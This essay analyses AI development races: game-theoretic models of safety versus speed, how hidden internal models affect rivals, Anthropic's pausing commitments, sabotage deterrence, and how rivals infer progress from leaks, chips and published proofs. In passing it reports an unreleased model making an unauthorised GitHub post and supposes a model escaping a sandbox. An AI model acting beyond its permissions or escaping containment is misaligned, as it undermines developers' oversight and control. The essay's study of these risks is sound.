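Take two teams with maximum enmity, and let capabilities range from 0 to 2. If both happen to have 1.5, public information drives safety to zero and makes disaster certain, whereas under secrecy each would choose 0.75 and the risk would be 25%. If one has 1.5 and the other 0.5, the leader takes every precaution under public information and the risk is zero, but under secrecy it is still 25%. Averaged over all pairs, their formulas give these results:

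| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the second row, public information is safer than private information, even though the best performer always wins. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception for races with low enmity and little difference in capability, but their abstract states the general rule without it.

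If the best performer always wins, a tie is as dangerous as it can be, because the smallest cut in safety is enough to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a developer that cuts corners against an equal rival only somewhat improves its chance of winning, which may not be worth the extra risk. Their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues as *m* grows and the race becomes more decisive, so the two papers' conclusions match for the most decisive races but differ on how far they extend to less decisive ones.

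Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always increases the risk when capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

### Where AI falls

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when researchers don't know what will work, and high near the end of development or when a new version builds on an established method. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly well how long it would take to build a bomb.

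Frontier AI has features of both stages. Developers use a broadly similar method, which they improve with more chips and better training, and that points to high decisiveness. But the top model usually loses its place quickly, so a small lead has not yet decided the race. It would if a model that speeds up research let its owner steadily widen its lead, but the evidence so far is that this feedback is too weak.

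Developers' beliefs about *m* matter more here than its true value. A company convinced that the first to automate AI research will win everything will act as if *m* were high, and learning that a rival is level with it could be dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries, gives the advantage from racing as (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. Halving the uncertainty doubles the advantage, so confident forecasts can make a race more dangerous even if they are wrong.

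Enmity is probably lower between companies than between hostile states, since a company that comes second may still have a profitable business. At *m* = 8, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that equal rivals choose, from 0.25 to 0.5. But a developer that considers its rivals reckless might think their victory almost as bad as a disaster.

Internal deployment also breaks an assumption that both models share, that only the winner's safety matters. A company that lets an unreliable model run its experiments takes a risk whether or not it later wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the winner's precautions count for a share *γ* of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. The same derivation for two equal rivals then gives

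*s* = min(1, 2[*γ* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *γ*)]/(*mη*)).

If both sides' precautions count equally, safety at *m* = 8 and *η* = 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Each side bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but controls only half of the result. In the simulations, this effect raises the risk whether capabilities are public or private.

### Could secrecy cool the race?

Stix and colleagues suggest that keeping the best systems in-house could end up "effectively selectively 'cooling' the race". They offer no model or evidence for this, and in the same passage they expect companies to put all their effort into improving those systems internally. Fewer releases would calm the market, but research could continue at full speed.

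Still, secrecy could plausibly make research itself less hurried, because a company may not know it has a close rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the space race. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave little priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. He changed his mind when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that month. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958, only four months after Sputnik.

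The paper's example of a programme that stayed hidden is South Africa's, which assembled and stored its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to block exports of nuclear fuel, but the programme did not set off a race, and the international response was moderate because other governments did not realise how far it had got. The examples were chosen partly because they fit the paper's argument, so they show that concealment can cool a race but not how often it does.

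In the model, cooling depends on mistaken beliefs. Suppose two developers are actually equal, with *m* = 8 and *η* = 1, but each misjudges the other and expects its rival to share that mistaken view.

| What each of the two equal developers believes | Safety each chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It is ahead by 0.5 | 0.52 | 48% |
| They are level | 0.25 | 75% |
| It is behind by 0.5 | 0.16 | 84% |

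Secrecy makes this race safer if it leaves developers complacent and more dangerous if it leaves them afraid. Developers who judge rivals by their products will tend to be complacent. But a developer with a much stronger model in-house has good reason to think its competitors have one too, especially after press reports that they do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about people. Pairs of participants played a race in which unsafe actions paid more immediately and moved them forward faster, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who fell behind turned to the unsafe actions. However, the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk. In a real race, others would share the harm, which might make people more careful for moral reasons or less careful because they would bear only part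 of it.

Knowing the gap doesn't always make the follower more cautious either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it deploys the unsafe version, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. A follower just short of parity is therefore more dangerous than one that has reached it, whereas in the models above near-parity is the most dangerous position.

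### Assuming the worst

The main objection to the cooling argument is that people who can't see a rival's progress may overestimate it. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Its leaders did not know how close Germany was to a bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty helps explain why they put speed before safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that the team could run more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was very unlikely, but some members remained worried until the first test, Trinity.

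Albert Einstein later regretted the support that had helped start the American effort. In 1947, Newsweek quoted him as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Ignorance about Germany does not fully explain the Manhattan Project's conduct, however. The Trinity test was in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then it had a large staff and budget, and the war with Japan was still going on. Better information might have kept the project from starting, but it did not slow the work once it was under way.

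The missile race of the 1950s is a weak example for a similar reason. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting about production. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that public information might have prevented the American build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead, although it may have planned many of them earlier.

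Even so, the mistake can greatly reduce safety. In the example with *m* at 8 and *η* at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 but believes its rival has caught up will choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.52. Hidden models make this error easy, since a rival's long silence already gives a company reason to worry.

### Restraint that depends on seeing

In the models so far, each side chooses its safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does next. Visibility is more valuable when rivals can respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed pace *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research and institutions can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.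 The firms can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

Pacing can hold because each firm expects that if it races, the other will too. Internal deployment can be modeled as a lag of length *L* before a rival sees a new capability. A firm can then race unnoticed throughout the lag and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if the rival races once it finds out.

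They find that pacing fails at any lag if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high enough, pacing can hold however long the lag is, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing. At risk levels in between, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag.

The next table applies their formula with invented numbers. In this example, a year of progress at top speed multiplies a firm's own profits by 1.8 and cuts its rival's by a third, firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety improves at half of top speed. The risk of disaster does not depend on how far capabilities are ahead of safety.

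| Yearly rate of disaster once capabilities outrun safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 3 months |
| 0.12 | 6 months |
| 0.15 | 15 months |
| 0.20 | 2.9 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any lag |

AI developers have so far disclosed delays of six weeks to more than a year. In this example, such delays would matter only in a narrow range of disaster rates just above 0.10. At lower rates, the firms would race even if they could see each other's models immediately, and at much higher rates, they could keep to a safe pace without seeing them. Different numbers in the example would shift the range, and nobody knows the actual rate of disaster.

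Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it publicly. But a model can speed up research and cause accidents as soon as staff start using it. Faster research would make secret racing more tempting, while earlier accidents would make it less so. Visibility makes an agreement to slow down easier to sustain if the firms want one, and outside evaluators who report on internal models could shorten the lag before rivals learn of them. Visibility doesn't guarantee restraint, though, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

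This is why their conclusion about information differs so much from that of Armstrong and colleagues. If each team chooses its precautions only once, a team that learns a rival is close learns only how fast it must move to compete. Firms that can keep adjusting can also learn that the rival is keeping to a slower pace.

### Anthropic's rule about pausing

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk is an example of this problem. Under earlier versions, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic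 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, gives the company's reasons for making some of its commitments depend on its competitors. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

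One of Anthropic's commitments applies when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" roughly means that AI could replace the company's whole research staff or has already doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic has reported no such doubling, so the commitment has probably not applied yet.

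A leader that slows down because it is clearly ahead is acting like the leader in the table at the start of this section. But it needs to know that it is ahead, and its rivals' strongest models may be internal. Suppose Anthropic has four serious competitors and thinks each has a 10% chance of secretly being close. If those chances are independent, it can be only 66% sure that none is close. To be 95% sure, it would need to put each chance at 1.3% or less. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply.

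Secrecy therefore makes the company less likely to have to pause under this rule, even when it is far ahead. If two companies adopted the rule, both could be hiding strong models and neither would pause, even though each would have been willing to slow down if sure it was ahead. But if the two were level, revealing their capabilities would not help, because the rule would not require either to pause.

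A second commitment covers that case. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its work until it has done so. To act on this, Anthropic needs information about rivals' safety measures, which the race models of Emery-Xu and Armstrong leave out. In principle, a developer could show rivals its precautions without showing how capable its models are. This would avoid alarming a rival by revealing that it is close behind. In practice the two are hard to separate, because whether precautions are sufficient depends on what the model can do.

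Anthropic could still pause in cases these commitments don't cover, and its policy says it would strongly consider doing so. But rivals can't count on that, and critics can't hold the company to a promise that depends on its own estimate of everyone else's progress.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States, unlike companies, can also threaten each other's projects openly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by attacking its data centres. The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

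The threat works only if rivals notice the bid in time. A payoff table helps show how much they need to notice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set it out in *Against racing to AGI* to represent the views of people who favour racing. If two states both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the results below are an illustration.

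Suppose one state secretly starts racing and the other finds out in time with probability *d*. If the other state can respond only by racing too, the secret racer's expected payoff is 4 − 2*d*, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back if *d* is more than a half. If the other state can sabotage the project and leave the secret racer with nothing, the expected payoff is 4(1 − *d*), and holding back is better if *d* is more than a quarter. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter racing at a lower chance of discovery, but a state with only a 20% chance of being discovered in time would still race.

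A very large data centre is difficult to hide, but rivals can see much less of what runs inside it. From outside, a cluster on which an unreleased model is improving its successor may look the same as one answering customers' questions. A state or company could therefore take the most important step towards dominance by changing how it uses chips that its rivals have already counted.

Poor visibility can also lead to attacks on the wrong target. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival is close to a decisive advantage. It would lose 100 if the rival got there, and 15 from retaliation and other damage if it sabotaged the rival. Sabotage has the lower expected loss, 15 compared with 20 for waiting, but there is an 80% chance that the government would be attacking a state that was not close to a decisive advantage. Fear of such an attack would also give states a reason to conceal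 or disperse their projects, much as South Africa hid its weapons partly to avoid isolation and retaliation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They consider it especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Their alternatives to racing include international cooperation and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures". They also doubt that winning a race would bring complete domination. Governments that shared this doubt would have less reason to race or to attack a rival that was racing.

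Supporters of the proposal can reply that uncertainty also works in its favour, because a state planning a secret project can't be sure that spies or defectors won't expose it. The Soviet Union had informants inside the Manhattan Project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. This is a reason to expect some visibility even among determined rivals, but the spying helped the Soviet Union catch up and did not persuade the United States to stop.

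Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a bargain that relies less on threats of attack. The follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The follower can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the agreement enforces itself without perfect monitoring. When being ahead is very valuable, though, the bargain works only if the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small. Two states that hide their best models from each other may not know whether the advantage is in that range.

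## What can rivals infer, and why do developers reveal?

A promise to slow down when clearly ahead, or a threat to sabotage a dangerous project, works only if companies and governments can judge how far their rivals have got. They have some evidence, because documents leak, employees talk or change jobs, large data centres are hard to hide, companies publish results from models they haven't released, and accidents force companies to explain themselves. Some of this evidence appears before a model exists, and some only months after staff have started using it. Most of it shows that a rival has something new, but not how good it is.

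### What Flerov noticed in 1942

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and no other new work on fission by the leading American physicists, who had published a great deal about it two years earlier. He concluded that the research had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

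Flerov was right about the project. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission so that Germany could not use them, and by 1942 their government was funding a secret effort to build a bomb. But he could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. They achieved their first controlled chain reaction only in December 1942. His letter was probably not the only cause of the Soviet programme, because in 1941 Soviet spies had sent Moscow a British report on building a bomb.

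Flerov could draw a conclusion from missing papers because he knew how many to expect. If a group publishes an average of ten papers a year on a subject, at random times, the chance of a year without one is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so such a gap is almost certainly not due to chance. If the group averages one paper a year, the chance is e^(−1), or 37%, and a year without papers is weak evidence of anything. Frontier developers are closer to the second case, since they already treat most details of how they train models as trade secrets.

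### Leaks and talk

In March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model* (2026). Among them were two nearly identical drafts of a post announcing a new model, called Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. The drafts placed the model in a new class above Opus, until then Anthropic's most powerful line, and claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. After Fortune broke the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change".

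Rivals rarely get information this good. The drafts gave the model's class and its strongest area, hacking, where Anthropic thought it was far ahead of every other model. They also described the model as very expensive to run, which is more credible than the praise because a company has little reason to exaggerate its costs. But the passages the press reported contained no test scores, so rivals still had to guess how much "dramatically higher" meant.

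The leak happened because somebody had overlooked a setting. It came about a month after Anthropic's staff started using the model and gave rivals only 11 days' notice before the official announcement. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. Such news gives competitors a rough timetable but little information about the model's quality, because much of a model's ability comes from later training.

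Employees are a steadier source. In a July 2025 post that Willison quotes, an OpenAI researcher wrote that people who work at a frontier lab usually know where capabilities stand "months before anyone else". Some talk to reporters, as the two dozen sources for the Axios report on unreleased models did. Others change employers, and though they can't take documents with them, they remember which methods worked and how good the best model was when they left. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, since task horizons nearly triple in six months at the current pace.

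Even a rumour can start a race. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI said it took on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, when it heard that other researchers were close to a solution. One of them was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working on the problem in his own time. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. It announced its result in September 2026, the same day Alpöge and his co-author, Tristan Buckmaster, posted theirs. The two men accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which the company denies.

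Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory predicts this reaction. It is a single case, and the prize was a mathematical result instead of a product. But OpenAI stated its own reason, which is better evidence than a guess from the timing.

### Chips and accidents

Rivals get their earliest warning from data centres, because a company has to build them before it can train a model there. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites this alongside an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing to answer users. That would have left about 280,000 chips for training and experiments.

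A rival could use these figures to estimate the largest training run OpenAI could do, but not the one it would choose. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. But Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because researchers had found ways of improving a model that needed less computation. A rival who counted chips would have expected a much larger model.

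Suppose a rival can't tell whether a company used 100,000 or 250,000 chips for a training run. Its estimate of the computing power is then uncertain by a factor of 2.5. On the relation between computing power and ability that Cunningham and colleagues use, that factor corresponds to about 6 points on Epoch's index, or five months of progress at the present pace. Some of the disclosed internal leads are shorter than five months.

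Accidents are the least predictable source of information for rivals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reported that the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, revealed an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the same article, OpenAI disclosed an unauthorised GitHub post by its long-horizon model at least ten weeks after the model made it. The model must therefore have been in use by about 11 May, somewhat earlier than its mathematical result alone suggests.

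A serious accident, such as a model escaping a sandbox, can be good evidence of the model's abilities. But the company usually chooses when to explain what happened, and rivals learn nothing this way about a strong model that causes no accidents.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

One advantage of a mathematical proof over other evidence is that people can check it without access to the model that found it. A proof also reveals little about how the developer trained the model. OpenAI used such proofs in July 2025, when it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Former medallists had graded the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no plans to release that model, or a similar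 one, in the following months.

By 2026 the models were solving problems that professionals had failed to solve. In May OpenAI announced that its long-horizon model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians in advance and published their reactions, according to *an openai model solved famous math* (2026), an unofficial repost of an article. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Although OpenAI chose these readers, endorsements from named specialists are still good evidence that the result holds.

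Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reported results from an internal version of the model. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for its Sol model. Competitors could infer that the new model was both good at hard problems and cheap to use on them, but they could test this only after Astra went on sale.

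The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, largely written by a model it had not released. A day later it withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

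About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable. He worries about the results without a Lean version and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

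The release is weaker evidence of the model's strength than the number of results suggests. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on about 9% of them. Whether that rate is high depends on how hard the problems were, and OpenAI has not listed the ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI also said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland considers this unverified until outsiders can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

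Anthropic's main result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. If it is true, all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, and prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper, and two outside specialists examined it. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis.

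On 20 November, 102 days later, Alpöge published a proof of the whole hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, using an unreleased research version, according to Mills. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no full written version. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they were satisfied the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked:

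- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where specialists had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Anthropic staff then shortened the code to about 76,000 lines. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each checked the proof and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). People still do not fully understand the argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution.

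Lean checks are weaker when nobody has agreed on the formal statement beforehand. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper, although he thinks the code does solve the problem (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it. They have since released the material. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post, calls the announcement a publicity stunt and argues that a month of secrecy prevented anyone from challenging misleading claims.

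The Riemann proof is the best public evidence that a developer's internal models can do something remarkable, but it is hard to tell how much of the achievement belongs to the model. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A rival can't tell how the same model would have done with a less skilled partner, or how many failed attempts came first. Mathematics may also make these models look more capable than they are in other fields, because computers can check proofs automatically, which gives a model a great deal of reliable practice. A large lead in mathematics doesn't imply an equally large lead in running AI experiments.

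Results of this kind can be only days old when rivals see them, even if the developer has had the model for months. Alpöge says he found the proof late on a Sunday, and he published it the following Friday. One of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew is dated 18 September, 18 days before its release.

### When silence looks like weakness

Rivals learn most from what a developer chooses to publish, so its reasons for publishing matter. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a firm might voluntarily reveal private information. Their argument starts with buyers or investors who know that a firm could prove how good its product is and wonder why it doesn't.

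Suppose three AI companies have internal models that would score 100, 50 and 30 on a test. Investors know the three scores but not which company has which. Each company can prove its score at no cost, and each wants investors to think highly of it. If no company reveals its score, investors expect each to have scored 60, the average.

| What happens | Company A (100) | Company B (50) | Company C (30) |
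|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reveals | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A reveals | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| B also reveals | 100 | 50 | 30 |

Suppose three companies have scores of 100, 50 and 30, and investors know the scores but not which company has which. If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, 60. Company A gains 40 points by revealing its 100. Investors then value the other two at their average of 40, so Company B, which would have stayed silent at 60, does better by revealing its 50. Investors can then infer that Company C has the remaining score of 30. Economists call this process unravelling.

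The argument holds only if proof is free. In the early 1980s, Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed that some firms can stay silent when disclosure is costly. If proof costs the equivalent of 30 points, Company A still reveals, because 70 is better than 60. Company B would be left with 20 if it revealed, which is less than the 30 it would get even if investors thought it was the weakest. B and C therefore stay silent, and investors value each at 40.

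Silence is even less informative when disclosure helps rivals, since the strongest company then has the most to lose. Suppose Company A's announcement would show competitors which methods to copy and make them speed up, lowering A's value by 75 points. Revealing would leave it with 25, less than the lowest value investors could put on it, so it stays silent whatever the others do. Investors now know that a silent company may be the best of the three. If revealing would lower Company B's value by any amount, B also stays silent, since silence gives it 60, which is more than its true score. This is close to Anton and Yao's conclusion that the largest inventions stay secret.

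Investors must also know that a company has something to reveal. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that if a firm might have no news, a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report.

Mathematical results come unusually close to meeting Grossman and Milgrom's assumptions, because outsiders can easily check a Lean proof and rivals learn little about training from a finished theorem. This helps explain why developers that keep a model in-house still publish its theorems. By the same argument, a sceptical reader would assume that the unsolved problems and prompts OpenAI left out in October make the model look less impressive, since it could have listed them with little downside. OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving them out, such as not wanting competitors to work on the same problems.

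### Informing investors and rivals at once

A company often wants to look strong to investors and harmless to competitors, but both read the same announcements. Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modelled this conflict in 1983. Their firm needs outside money for its research. To show investors how well the research is going, it has to disclose part of what it has learned, which also helps its competitors. Firms with better results choose to disclose more, and investors pay more for their shares.

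A simplified example shows how the need for money changes the decision. Suppose a company is worth *V* = 100 because its internal model is strong. Investors can't tell whether the model is strong or weak, so they pay a price based on a value of *P* = 70. The company has to raise an amount *K*, and disclosure would reduce its value by *x* because rivals would catch up faster. Its existing owners gain from disclosure if

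*x* < *K*(*V*/*P* − 1).

If the company needs to raise 10, it should disclose only if helping its rivals costs less than about 4. If it needs to raise 30, it should accept a cost of up to about 13, because it would lose more by selling so many underpriced shares. Grossman and Milgrom's argument strengthens the incentive to disclose, because once investors expect strong companies to disclose, they treat a silent company as weak. If a weak company is worth 40, *P* falls to 40, and the strong company should accept a cost of up to 45 to raise the same 30.

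Frontier developers depend on outside money, so they have strong reasons to reveal their progress. The Decoder expected OpenAI and Anthropic to time the release of their strongest models to suit the stock market listings they were planning for 2026. The blog post criticising the Yang–Mills announcement suggests that the publicity may have helped OpenAI's listing, but offers no evidence of the company's motive.

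Alpöge's announcement does not fit this explanation well. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in its share sale, and he published the Riemann proof a day afterwards, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Alpöge already had the proof before the sale, and a company that wanted to impress investors would have published it then. He had asked chief executive Dario Amodei about announcing it and wrote that there was "a constraint to respect", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He did not say what the constraint was, but the share sale is the most likely one. Companies selling shares can be sued over misleading statements, so they tend to say little outside the official documents. Bhattacharya and Ritter's model leaves out these rules, which can keep a company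 quiet just when it most needs money.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI published figures that developers normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. He argued that all developers should publish the same measure and use it to agree on common limits on development.

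The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A lower *L* is better. If *L* uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−*L*) is the typical probability the model gave to the right token. OpenAI measures *L* on a held-out portion of its own code.

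| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model behind the mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in the figure can accompany large changes in ability. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking mathematics began to appear once OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining itself is conceivable as early as 2027.

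He acknowledges that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI's graph covers more models than the essay's text. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and that the next internal model is better still. On this reading, rivals learned roughly when OpenAI's pretraining began to improve sharply, and that OpenAI has a stronger base model than the one it sells.

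Only Microsoft could immediately compare its models with OpenAI's, because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic and Google can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, so they can see how fast OpenAI is improving but not whether they are ahead of it. The disclosure probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than a full disclosure would have.

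Pachocki's essay describes Bhattacharya and Ritter's trade-off almost word for word, but he accepts informing rivals in return for shared safety measures, while the firm in their model does so for cheaper finance. The figures also make OpenAI look strong, and they came out three days after its main competitor went public, so investors may have been part of the intended audience. But investors can't check the numbers, and a call to limit development is an odd way to attract them. Both motives could have been present, and the timing alone can't distinguish between them.

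The reaction to the essay followed Grossman and Milgrom's logic. Several researchers called on other companies to publish their own figures, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin argued that OpenAI's release showed that the information can't be very commercially sensitive. If every other developer published, outsiders would wonder what the last holdout was hiding.

Anthropic had published nothing comparable, but readers can infer little about its models from that. thezvi points out that the company was in a legally restricted period after its share sale until 14 December, and that it might face claims if it published an important figure that its sale documents had omitted. Silence after that date would be harder to attribute to legal limits. Any figure Anthropic did publish would use different test data and perhaps a different tokenizer, so readers could follow Anthropic's progress over time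 but couldn't rank the figure against OpenAI's.

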